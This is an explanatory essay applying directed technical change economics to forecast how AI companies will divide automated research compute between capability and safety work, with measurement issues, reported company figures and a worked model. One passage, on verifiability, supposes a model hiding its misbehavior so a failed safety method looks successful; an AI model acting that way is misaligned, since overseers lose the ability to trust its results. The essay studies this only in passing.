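# Which Research Directions Automated AI Research Will Favor: A Forecast from Directed Technical Change Theory

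## What directed technical change is and why it bears on automated AI research

Directed technical change is the branch of economics that explains why inventors work on one kind of technology and not another. Much of growth theory treats technical progress as a single quantity that rises faster or slower. In this branch, progress also has a direction, because inventors choose the work that will earn the most for the effort it takes. Economists developed the theory largely to explain wages, for instance why the machines of early industrial England replaced skilled craftsmen while the computers of the late twentieth century raised the pay of college graduates. The theory also bears on automated AI research, because AI companies now hand a growing part of their own research to AI systems, and somebody has to decide what those systems work on.

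A company with a million AI researchers would have to decide which problems to assign them. Forecasters take numbers of that size seriously. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing resources. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the chips OpenAI already had in 2025 could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. It compares the amount of text the chips could generate in a day with the amount a person processes in a day of reading, thinking and writing. The estimate applies only to tasks that models could do at the time. By comparison, the leading AI companies together employ something like 10,000 people.

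Actual use is smaller and growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of labor by agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for every workday of human labor. OpenAI describes the system as an automated research intern that can finish well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, but models are also improving at research judgment. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude matched a human researcher's choice of next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

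Two kinds of work compete for this labor. Capability research, such as developing a better training method, makes AI systems able to do more, or as much at lower cost. Safety research, such as developing a test that detects when a model is deceiving its users, makes AI systems less likely to cause harm, including by acting against their developers' intentions. Automated research means steps in either kind of research that AI systems carry out with little or no human labor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of the research process as running from choosing an idea through designing and running an experiment to analyzing the result.

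Opinions differ on whether automation will favor safety or capabilities research. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition gives companies a reason to put most of their human and AI labor into capabilities, leaving less for safety. Both can be true, because OpenAI's point is about what automated researchers can do, and the racing argument is about what companies have an incentive to do with them. Directed technical change theory deals with such incentives.

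### Scarcity and market size

The idea goes back to the British economist John Hicks, who remarked in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs spurs inventions that save on whichever input has become relatively expensive. If wages rise and the price of machinery does not, we should expect people to invent labor-saving machines. Economists took up the idea in the 1960s under the name of induced innovation, and in their accounts the scarcity of inputs determined the direction of invention.

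American wages were hard to reconcile with that view. Graduates became less scarce as their supply rose steeply in the late 1960s and the 1970s, so inventors should have turned to tools for other workers. The pay advantage of graduates fell for a while, but then climbed sharply as new technology raised the demand for their skills. To explain this, Acemoglu (1998), in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?*, started from the premise that new technologies suit skilled workers "by design" and not by nature. Many firms can use an invention at little extra cost, so the inventor's profit grows with the number of users. More graduates therefore meant a larger market for tools that graduates use. The larger supply of graduates lowered their pay advantage until the new tools arrived and raised it again, possibly above its original level.

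*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) turned this into a general framework with two forces. The *price effect* pulls invention toward whatever has become scarce and therefore more valuable. When the price of gasoline doubles, drivers will pay more for a fuel-efficient engine, so engineers work on such engines. The *market size effect* pulls invention toward technologies that more people will pay for. A programmer with an idea for an app writes it for a phone that a billion people carry before one that a million carry, because the work is about the same and the sales are higher.

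The two forces often oppose each other, because what is scarce usually has a small market. Which is stronger depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one thing can replace another. Below 1, the two things are complements, so having more of one makes people want the other more, and the price effect dominates. Above 1, they are substitutes, and invention follows the larger market. For workers with more and less education, nearly all the estimates Acemoglu uses lie between 1 and 2, which is why a glut of graduates could attract technology that favored them.

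Historical timing fits the theory in more than one period. American high school enrollment doubled in the 1910s, and white-collar workers' pay advantage dropped. In the 1920s the supply of these workers grew even faster, yet their pay advantage leveled off and then rose slightly. For the nineteenth century, Acemoglu (2002), in *Technical Change, Inequality, and the Labor Market*, suggests that the many unskilled workers in English cities made it profitable to introduce machines that replaced skill. The theory can explain these episodes, but other causes were at work in all of them, and they are weaker evidence than an experiment. Acemoglu also allows that the largest inventions may come from basic science, for reasons that have little to do with profit. In that case, the theory covers the direction in which people develop those inventions.

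The 1998 paper also applies the theory to trade. If American inventors can sell their technologies to firms in poor countries, the market for tools that suit unskilled workers grows. If those countries do not protect patents, the inventors earn nothing there, and trade shifts invention further toward tools for skilled workers at home. Only people who pay for a technology add to the size of its market. Similarly, an AI safety technique may protect millions of people who never buy an AI subscription, but it attracts research only to the extent that someone, perhaps a regulator, an insurer or a cautious customer, makes that protection worth money to the company doing the research.

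Here the elasticity describes how readily users would trade safety for capability. A hospital that cannot rely on a model gains little from a more capable version, so for the hospital capability and safety are complements. Someone who wants a quick first draft may accept more errors in exchange for more capability. Economists have decades of estimates of the elasticity between more and less educated workers but nothing comparable for capability and safety, so any figure for AI has to come from indirect evidence.

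### When the researcher is a machine

In Acemoglu's 1998 model, research uses some of the economy's general output rather than a separate supply of researchers. A given research effort takes the same amount of output whichever technology it goes to, so demand alone determines which technology gets more research. That simplification is hard to keep once AI systems do the research.

Automated researchers' labor is cheap and a company can copy it. Human specialists take years to train and rarely change fields, whereas a company can start more copies of a trained model whenever it has chips to run them, and can move those copies to another problem by changing their instructions. The direction of automated research should therefore respond to incentives faster than the direction of human research ever did. But if a model lacks some skill, a million copies of it may lack that skill too. Tadepalli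 (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Copies working in parallel also duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the workforce on a problem less than doubles the rate of progress. That gives even a company with little interest in safety a mild reason to spread its researchers across problems, since the last hundred thousand copies on a crowded problem add little.

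The machines also run on chips that companies use to train models, run experiments and serve customers. The processing power of these chips is called *compute*. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. Anthropic describes its compute in a similar way, as "a single, fungible pool", in a filing that Gan quotes. The customers' share is large but need not be the largest. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research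 and customers in 2025.

The real wage of an AI researcher, then, is whatever its chips would have produced elsewhere. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes this to an extreme and argues that if experiments are the bottleneck, an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best human is not worth running at all, because even one copy takes chips away from experiments. This assumes that good ideas are already plentiful and that the AI would supply ideas. But OpenAI's agents mostly write code, monitor training runs and fix technical problems, and high-level planning is a minimal part of their output. The company evidently finds this work worth the chips.

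Another factor is *verifiability*, meaning how easily and reliably someone can check a research result. AI systems do best where checking is easy. If the goal is a faster program, for example, a company can let agents try a thousand versions, discard the failures automatically and train the next model on the successes. Chan and colleagues warn that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure, since a model that hides its misbehavior can make a failed safety method look like a success. But some safety research is quite easy to check, such as finding inputs that break a model's safeguards, and some capability research can be very expensive to check, such as testing whether a new design still helps at full scale. Chan and colleagues also note that there is little data on whether AI has raised the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams.

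Even if automation speeds up capability research more than safety research, capability research may not get a larger share of resources. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, recall the economist William Baumol's observation that farming's share of the economy shrank as its productivity rose very fast. Growth comes to depend on what is essential yet hard to improve. If those who pay for AI regard capability and safety as complements, the same could happen to capability research, with progress becoming so easy that money and chips move to safety research, which lags. If they regard them as substitutes, the faster direction attracts still more resources. Forecasting where resources will go therefore requires an estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capability and safety, as well as a measure of how much automation speeds up research.

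### What a forecast can contain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) coined the term *differential technological development* for the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. This policy concerns the order in which technologies should arrive, whereas directed technical change describes the order that profit and cost will tend to produce.

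The theory uses figures for demand, the gain from automation and the cost of compute to predict whether automated research favors capability, and whether the ratio is closer to two to one or twenty to one. The figures from economics apply imperfectly to AI research. Acemoglu's model assumes free entry into research, but a handful of companies do most frontier AI work. The wage evidence also covers decades, while AI research changes within months.

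How much safety research is enough depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. Gan's model includes this risk but assumes its starting level. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving a certain amount of compute from customers to safety lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. We can't work out from profits which starting level is right. Depending on the risk, a company might need to put more than half its research into safety, or less than a twentieth.

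A forecast of the direction itself takes these steps:

1. Define capability and safety research closely enough to measure how resources divide between them today.
2. Write the model that links this division to demand, productivity and cost.
3. Estimate what those who pay will give for progress in each direction.
4. Estimate how much automation speeds up each.
5. Account for compute, which both directions need.
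6. Test whether an early lead in one direction grows or corrects itself.
7. Combine the estimates into a forecast without new policy.
8. Use the record of past attempts to redirect innovation to choose a policy that could change the result.

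## Defining the two directions and measuring today's split

The research split, r, is the resources used for capability research divided by the resources used for safety research. If a company uses ten chips for capability research for every chip it uses for safety research, r is 10. Calculating r requires classifying each project as capability or safety, and much of the work at an AI company could count as either.

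### Drawing the line

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for use in laws or voluntary commitments that would limit the compute companies spend on improving AI. They want a limit based on it to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies rename or rearrange their projects to escape it. They also want experts to mostly agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

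The simplest definition that passes these tests counts everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield make exceptions, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", because companies should be able to use their remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They would drop either exception if it proved too hard to judge.

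Westover and Sheffield would also rather count a harmless project as capability work than let a project that speeds up AI pass as something else. If a regulator enforcing a limit on compute wrongly counts a study of model honesty as capability work, the company has a little less compute for such studies. Wrongly exempting a project that improves training is worse, because the company can then move more and more chips into projects like it, and the limit stops working. Westover and Sheffield are not very concerned with how projects that use little compute are classified.

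Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, similarly count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when the work also improves safety. Their central examples are running experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and using models to support any of these. They admit that the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases.

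Unlike a regulator, a forecaster needs an estimate that is neither too high nor too low, and counting every doubtful project as capability work pushes r up. One solution is to calculate r twice. Let C be the share of research that serves only capability, S the share that serves only safety, and M the share that serves both. Counting mixed work as capability, as the regulator does, gives r = (C + M) / S. Counting it as safety gives r = C / (S + M). If C is 80%, S is 6% and M is 14%, the same research has an r of about 16 by the first count and 4 by the second.

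### Three borderline cases

Training a model to follow instructions serves a safety aim, because it makes the model less likely to do something its user did not want, but it also makes the model far more useful. After OpenAI trained versions of its GPT-3 model on human feedback in 2022, people preferred answers from a version less than a hundredth the size of the original to the original's answers. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, this kind of training is capability work. A finer count would classify training by what it teaches. Teaching a model to fill in a spreadsheet as asked adds to what it can do, whereas teaching it to check with the user before deleting files mostly prevents harm.

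Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is harder to classify because the same technique can serve either direction. One team might find an internal signal that appears when a model is lying and use it to build a lie detector. Another might find parts of the network that contribute nothing and remove them, so the model needs less compute to run. Until someone uses a finding, classifying the work means guessing how people will use it. That guess could matter a lot in a count of researchers, but it may matter little in a count of compute if the project uses few chips.

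Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A safety team can use a test of hacking skill to judge how dangerous a model is, and a company may delay a release based on the result. A training team can run the same test every day and keep whichever training method raises the score. The code and chips are identical in both cases, so the classification has to depend on who acts on the result.

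Dean and Larsen suggest records that would help with all three. Companies would log the code and data behind each research job, any further jobs it started, and whether a model's output was used in training. An auditor could then trace what an interpretability project or an evaluation led to, instead of relying on the team's name. The records would work less well for tracing ideas. If a researcher reads a safety team's report and thinks of a better training method, the log would not show the connection.

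### Researchers, money and compute

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the number of researchers, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labor. Any of these could be used to measure the split between capability and safety research, but they would give different results.

Researchers are the easiest to count, and outsiders can estimate their number from public sources. But a headcount leaves out the labor of AI systems, which at OpenAI already exceeds human labor, and two teams of the same size may use very different numbers of agents. A headcount also assigns each researcher to one direction, although many divide their time between the two. Chan and colleagues propose recording how researchers spend their hours, which would account for divided time but takes more effort.

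Measuring in money puts salaries and chips into one unit, but spending can rise just because prices do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the enormous pay packages Meta used to recruit top researchers in 2025, and a rise of about 30% in the price of renting AI chips in the first months of 2026. A company that pays twice as much for the same researcher doesn't get twice as much research. If companies bid hardest for people who can improve capabilities, spending figures will overstate how much capability research they do.

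Compute covers both the experiments and the AI workers, and Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But measuring by compute undervalues work that is mainly thinking. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 150 of them in safety, and each capability researcher uses three times as many chips as each safety researcher. Safety then has 15% of the people and less than 6% of the compute, so r is about 6 by headcount and 17 by compute.

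Compute is the best of the three measures for a forecast about automated research, because AI researchers cannot work without it and a company can move it from one direction to the other within days. Headcount is still a useful check. If safety's share of compute falls while its share of researchers stays the same, the company may simply have started a large training run.

### What Anthropic has measured

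In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, and Anthropic expects the figures to change if one happens.

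The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety research in the week of July 13 to 20. If everything else counts as capability research, r is 94 divided by 6, or about 16.

Anthropic regards 6% as a conservative estimate. Like Dean and Larsen, it did not count work that improves both capability and safety as safety research. It also left out the compute for safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. Leaving them out is reasonable in a measure of research, because running a classifier protects people today without adding to knowledge about safety. But the choice has a large effect on r. In a hypothetical example by Dean and Larsen, a company puts 64% of its compute into capability research, 4% into other research and 4% into classifiers. If the other research counts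 as safety work, r is 16. Counting the classifiers as well lowers it to 8.

A single week may also be unrepresentative. Training a new model can occupy a large part of a company's chips for weeks, and safety's share would rise when the run ended even if the safety teams used no more compute than before. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share does not represent the company's whole effort on safety.

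Anthropic also gave a figure of 12%, but press reports disagree about what it measures. IT之家 reports that 12% of the compute used in AI-driven research went to safety, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used 12% of all research compute. The difference matters for a forecast because the figure is evidence about research direction only if IT之家 is right. In that case, Anthropic's AI researchers do proportionally more safety work than the company as a whole.

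If IT之家 is right, AI-driven research can use at most half of the research compute, since otherwise its safety part alone would exceed 6% of the total. Suppose it uses a quarter. Its safety work then takes 3% of all research compute, and the other 3% that goes to safety is only 4% of the compute used by the rest of the research. Safety's share would be three times as large in AI-driven research as in the rest. Even this would be weak evidence that automation favors safety, because Anthropic may count its big training runs as human-led, which would lower safety's share of the human-led part whatever the AI researchers were doing. IT之家's account is more detailed, but EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, which fits EconoTimes's reading. A forecast should not rest on the 12% until it is clear which reading is right.

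Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation on a scale that Epoch AI had proposed, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI, while none of it was fully autonomous. The grades may overstate Claude's contribution because a Claude model assigned them, and the estimate may miss work that nobody wrote down. The 26% also covers AI research and development as a whole, so measuring its direction directly would require grading safety and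 capability tasks separately. Anthropic's task categories could be a starting point.

The oversight figures concern safety in use more than safety research. In August, Anthropic's live monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work, marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes the 50 or so most urgent to people. As agents do more research, such monitoring will use more chips. If companies report the extra chips as safety research, the measured split will move toward safety even if the number of new safety ideas stays the same.

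Outside checks on such numbers are still limited. METR, an organization that evaluates AI risks, used extensive access to Anthropic to judge how much AI speeds up the company's research, and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR did not assess the direction of research, but an audit of the split would run into the same problem, because a convincing description of what counts as capability research may itself contain useful research ideas.

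### Company accounts and other companies

Financial accounts show how much compute could go to research. Gan finds from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers, which agrees with Anthropic's filing. Some of this may not be research, since companies also use models internally and leave some chips idle. If all of it were research and safety received 6% of it, safety research would take a little over 4% of the company's total compute.

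Gan's model assumes a similar starting point, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. This gives an r of 10, which is somewhat more favorable to safety than Anthropic's split during the week in July.

For other companies, the available estimates cover only total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic probably more than a million. Google owned far more than either, but about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and its other products use some of the rest. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind used slightly less than half of the company's total. A safety share for Google DeepMind would therefore depend on which of Google's chips one counts, as well as on how one classifies its research projects.

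In 2023, as Gan recalls, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is 20,000, or just over 1% of what OpenAI had two years later. Chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received in 2023 would raise the figure. But because the pledge didn't cover compute secured later, its share of the total shrinks quickly when the total grows about fourfold a year. If a company instead held safety at 6% of a total growing that fast, it would have four times as much safety compute after a year, and could halve the share and still double the amount.

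### From resources to results

In Gan's model, the pace of progress grows with the square root of compute, so halving the compute for capability research slows progress only to about 71% of its previous pace. If both directions followed that rule and were otherwise equally productive, a 16-to-1 split in compute would make capability advance four times as fast as safety. Differences in productivity could widen or close that gap, and automation may change those differences.

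Finding out requires measuring results as well as resources. Chan and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on safety and capability research tasks, asking staff how much AI speeds up their work, and running randomized trials that compare people and AI. The tests and surveys are the easiest to start with. Staff estimates are less reliable for safety research, because its results are often harder to check.

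Once anyone attaches consequences to these measures, companies will also have a reason to relabel their work. A project that filters training data to make a model better at mathematics might also remove some toxic text, and its managers could truthfully call it a safety project. Dean and Larsen list misclassification and the use of outside computers among the evasions that worry them most, and note that both can happen without explicit deception. They want companies to publish descriptions of about 30 projects outside capability research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute each uses. They argue that stricter auditing could keep the error near 6% even when companies try to evade the rules. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error may be small enough to tell whether capability research takes 60% or 20% of the total, but it would be too large to tell whether safety research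 takes 4% or 8%.

Results can be relabeled too. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tested how many safety benchmarks measure something other than capability. They combined each language model's scores on ordinary capability tests into a single number, then calculated how closely that number correlated with scores on each safety benchmark across many models. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions and had a correlation of about 0.8. A developer could therefore report progress on truthfulness just by training a more capable model.

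The result sometimes depended on the choice of score. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards a model for getting more answers right. It correlated almost perfectly with capability, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated only weakly. The models Ren and colleagues tested are now old, and the correlations may differ for current ones, but anyone can repeat the check by testing whether a safety score still improves among models of equal capability.

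A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, even if the improvement came from general training. But in that case capability research produced the improvement, and a forecaster who credits it to safety teams will overestimate how much safety progress those teams produce with their share of the compute.

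## Writing the model of how research resources are divided

If a company puts sixteen times as much compute into capability research as into safety research, it presumably expects the last chip in each to earn about the same, since otherwise it could gain by moving chips between them. Acemoglu's 2002 model of directed technical change applies this reasoning to inventors choosing which of two groups of workers to make machines for. With a few changes, the model also gives a formula for the research split r.

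### Acemoglu's model

Acemoglu (2016) derives the model's equations one at a time in the lecture slides *Directed Technological Change and Applications*. The economy has H graduates and L other workers, and each group produces its own good with machines that only it can use. In construction, for example, graduates might draw plans with design software while other workers put up the buildings with cranes. Final output combines the two goods, and ε measures how easily one good can replace the other.

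Someone who invents a new kind of machine gets a permanent patent and sells copies at a fixed markup. Firms buy more copies if their good sells for a higher price, and also if they have more workers to use the machines. The profit from one kind of machine for graduates is therefore

π_H = β · p_H^(1/β) · H

where p_H is the price of the graduates' good and β is the share of its revenue that goes to wages. The formula for the other workers is the same with L in place of H. Dividing the first by the second gives the relative profit:

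π_H / π_L = (p_H / p_L)^(1/β) · (H / L)

The first factor is the price effect and the second is the market size effect. If there are twice as many graduates as other workers and the two goods sell for the same price, a machine for graduates earns twice as much as a machine for other workers.

But the prices depend on the number of workers. More graduates draw more plans, and plans become cheaper. To work out the net effect, Acemoglu combines ε and β into a derived elasticity of substitution between the two groups of workers. Call it d (Acemoglu's letter is σ, which is better kept for how easily compute can replace research labor):

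d = 1 + (ε − 1) · β

If wages take two-thirds of revenue and ε is 2, d is about 1.67. It is above 1 whenever ε is, and below 1 whenever ε is. Replacing the prices in the profit formula with the quantities that determine them gives

π_H / π_L = γ^(ε/d) · (N_H / N_L)^(−1/d) · (H / L)^((d−1)/d)

Here N_H and N_L are the numbers of kinds of machine people have invented so far for each group, and γ is the weight of the graduates' good relative to the other good in final output. The exponent on N_H / N_L is negative because each new machine for graduates makes plans cheaper, which lowers the profit on the next such machine. The exponent on H / L is positive if d is above 1, which makes the larger group more profitable to invent for, and negative if d is below 1.

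Now suppose that a dollar of research produces η times as many new kinds of machine for graduates as for other workers. Inventors will work on both only if a dollar earns the same in each, so η times the relative profit must equal 1. Solving for the ratio of machines gives

N_H / N_L = η^d · γ^ε · (H / L)^(d−1)

If graduates have fewer machines than this formula implies, all research goes into machines for graduates until the ratio is right. After that, both numbers grow at the same rate, so the ratio of research spending must be N_H / N_L divided by η:

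spending on H / spending on L = η^(d−1) · γ^ε · (H / L)^(d−1)

This is also the ratio of the two groups' total wages, so inventors divide research spending in proportion to what each group earns. Making it easier to invent machines for graduates raises the graduates' share of research spending only if d is above 1. If d is below 1, inventors produce more machines for graduates but spend a smaller share of research money on those machines.

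### Why invention favors the abundant group

Suppose the number of graduates doubles, the number of other workers stays the same, and d is 1.5. With the old machines, the wage of graduates relative to other workers would fall to 63% of its previous level. Inventors respond by producing more machines for graduates, until the ratio N_H / N_L is 1.41 times what it was, and the relative wage recovers to 71%.

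If d is 0.5 instead, the relative wage of graduates first falls to 25% and inventors turn to machines for the *other* workers. This still helps graduates, because the two groups need each other's goods. When builders get better cranes, demand for plans goes up, and the relative wage of graduates recovers to 35%. In Acemoglu's model, then, new technology always raises the relative value of whichever group has become more abundant, compared with what it would have been with the old technology. Economists call this a bias toward the abundant factor, though it doesn't always mean that the abundant factor gets more of the research.

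In these examples, the new machines reverse only part of the fall in graduates' relative wage. In the strong version of the result, they raise it above its original level. Substituting the machine ratio into the wage formula shows that graduates' long-run relative wage is proportional to (H / L)^(d−2), so it rises with their number if d is above 2. With a d of 2.5, doubling the number of graduates first lowers their relative wage to 76% of its original level and then raises it to 141%.

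The estimates Acemoglu uses for the elasticity of substitution between more and less educated workers are mostly below 2, so the strong version narrowly fails for them in this model. If research builds on earlier research of the same kind, a lower elasticity is enough for the strong version to hold. Acemoglu also cites Hanlon's 2014 study of the cotton industry. When the American Civil War cut off American cotton, British inventors filed many new spinning patents, apparently directed at Indian cotton, which was harder to prepare but had become relatively abundant. The relative price of Indian cotton rose despite this abundance, as the strong version predicts.

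Acemoglu (2007), in *Equilibrium Bias of Technology*, tests how far these results depend on the model's details. The bias toward the abundant factor holds quite generally for technologies that act as if they multiplied the quantity of one factor, such as a tool that lets one graduate do the work of two. With other kinds of technology, it is easy to construct examples in which new technology becomes biased against a factor as that factor becomes more abundant, so the word "always" applies only within the model.

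The 2007 paper also shows that the price of the abundant factor can rise only if one party chooses the technology and another decides how much of the factor to use. A single firm that makes both choices never responds to a higher input price by demanding more of that input. Both cases apply to AI companies, which sell models to customers who decide how much to use them and also run the same models in their own research.

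### A version with two research directions

Economists have not yet applied this theory fully to AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how AI systems speed up the research that improves them, and list "Incorporating directed technical change" among the next steps. Gan describes two older models that divide research between consumption and safety. In Jones (2016), research produces ideas that raise consumption or ideas that save lives. In Aschenbrenner (2020), scientists work on consumption or safety technology. In both models, if the value of extra consumption declines quickly, resources move toward safety as society grows richer.

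The following version is an illustration of how Acemoglu's reasoning could apply to an AI company, and its numbers are examples, not estimates. The company has a fixed amount of resources and divides it between capability research (c) and safety research (s). Progress in each direction over some period, such as three months, is

Y_c = A_c · R_c^λ and Y_s = A_s · R_s^λ

R is the resources the direction receives, A is how productive they are, and λ, between 0 and 1, describes how progress responds to more resources. Tadepalli calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter" because researchers working in parallel can duplicate each other's work. The square-root rule for capability research in Gan's model corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

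Those who pay for AI give a certain amount for a unit of progress in each direction. Call these values v_c and v_s. Their ratio depends on how much progress there is of each kind:

v_c / v_s = κ · (Y_c / Y_s)^(−1/ε)

Relative demand, κ, is the ratio when the two quantities are equal. The elasticity of substitution, ε, determines how quickly the relative value of one kind of progress falls as payers get more of it. Suppose capability progress doubles relative to safety progress. The relative value of a further unit of capability progress then falls to 71% of what it was if ε is 2, 50% if ε is 1, and 25% if ε is 0.5.

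The company now looks for the split that earns the most.

1. One more unit of resources in capability research earns v_c · λ · A_c · R_c^(λ−1), and one more unit in safety research earns v_s · λ · A_s · R_s^(λ−1). If the first is larger, the company gains by moving resources to capability. It stops when the two are equal.

2. Dividing one by the other, λ cancels. The ratio R_c / R_s is r. The units of progress are arbitrary, so we can choose them to make A_c / A_s equal to 1 before automation. After automation the ratio is the relative productivity gain, a. The condition is then (v_c / v_s) · a · r^(λ−1) = 1.

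3. From the formulas for progress, Y_c / Y_s = a · r^λ. Putting this into the formula for relative value, and that into the condition, gives κ · (a · r^λ)^(−1/ε) · a · r^(λ−1) = 1.

4. Collecting the powers of a on one side and the powers of r on the other gives κ · a^((ε−1)/ε) = r^(1−λ+λ/ε).

5. Solving for r gives

r = [κ · a^((ε−1)/ε)]^(1/(1−λ+λ/ε))

If λ is 1, this simplifies to r = κ^ε · a^(ε−1). The result is Acemoglu's formula for research spending when the two groups of workers are the same size, with κ in place of γ and a in place of η, except that Acemoglu's exponent on η uses the derived elasticity d instead of ε.

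Multiplying the condition in the second step by r gives r = (v_c · Y_c) / (v_s · Y_s), so the company divides its resources in proportion to the total payers will spend on progress in each direction. If they will pay $9 billion for a year's capability progress and $1 billion for a year's safety progress, r is 9.

### What happens when capability research becomes twice as productive

Suppose automation raises the productivity of capability research by twice as much as that of safety research, so a is 2, and λ is 0.5. If ε is 2, a^((ε−1)/ε) is √2, or 1.41. The outer exponent is 1/0.75, or 1.33, so the research split becomes 1.41^1.33, or 1.59, times as large as before. Relative progress, a · r^λ, becomes 2 × √1.59, or 2.52, times as large. For three values of ε, the table gives the results as multiples of their levels before automation.

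| ε | Relative value of a unit of capability progress | Research split r | Capability progress relative to safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 0.63 | 1.59 | 2.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.59 |

If a company started with 6% of its research compute in safety, which was Anthropic's share in one week of July, that share would fall to just under 4% with an ε of 2, stay at 6% with an ε of 1, and rise to about 9% with an ε of 0.5.

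Faster capability research therefore pulls resources toward capability only if payers treat the two kinds of progress as substitutes. If payers treat them as complements, capability research loses resources as it becomes more productive, just as farming's share of the economy shrank.

A formula from Cunningham and colleagues helps show what an ε of 0.5 means. In their example, training a model requires two processes whose compute requirements add up, so making one extremely efficient doesn't reduce the compute the other needs. The same arithmetic applies to a company that must develop a product, then make it safe enough to sell, and wants to finish both as soon as possible. When automation doubles the development team's productivity, development takes less of the schedule, and moving some people to safety shortens the total time. Calculating the best division for this company gives exactly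 the 0.63 in the table.

In the model, an increase in a shifts relative progress toward capability at any elasticity above zero, because relative progress is proportional to a raised to the positive power ε / (ε(1−λ)+λ). Even with an ε of 0.1, where payers want capability and safety in nearly fixed proportions, doubling a raises capability progress by 13% relative to safety progress, although r falls to about a third of its old value. Resources move toward safety because it has fallen behind, but not enough to close the gap.

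Safety's measured share of compute could rise from 6% to 9% because the company has become more careful, or because automation helps capability research more than safety research. In the second case, safety is further behind than it was before.

The absolute amount of safety progress can rise or fall. Suppose automation doubles the productivity of capability research and does nothing for safety research. If safety research starts with a 6% share and ε is 2, safety progress slows by about 20% because the safety teams lose compute. If ε is 0.5, safety progress speeds up by about 24%, but the capabilities that safety research has to make safe increase by even more.

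The effects of changes in demand are easier to predict than those of changes in productivity, because their direction does not depend on whether ε is above or below 1. Higher relative demand for capability pulls resources toward it in either case. If κ doubles, r rises 2.52-fold with an ε of 2, twofold with an ε of 1 and 1.59-fold with an ε of 0.5. A productivity gain can shift resources in either direction, depending on whether ε is above or below 1.

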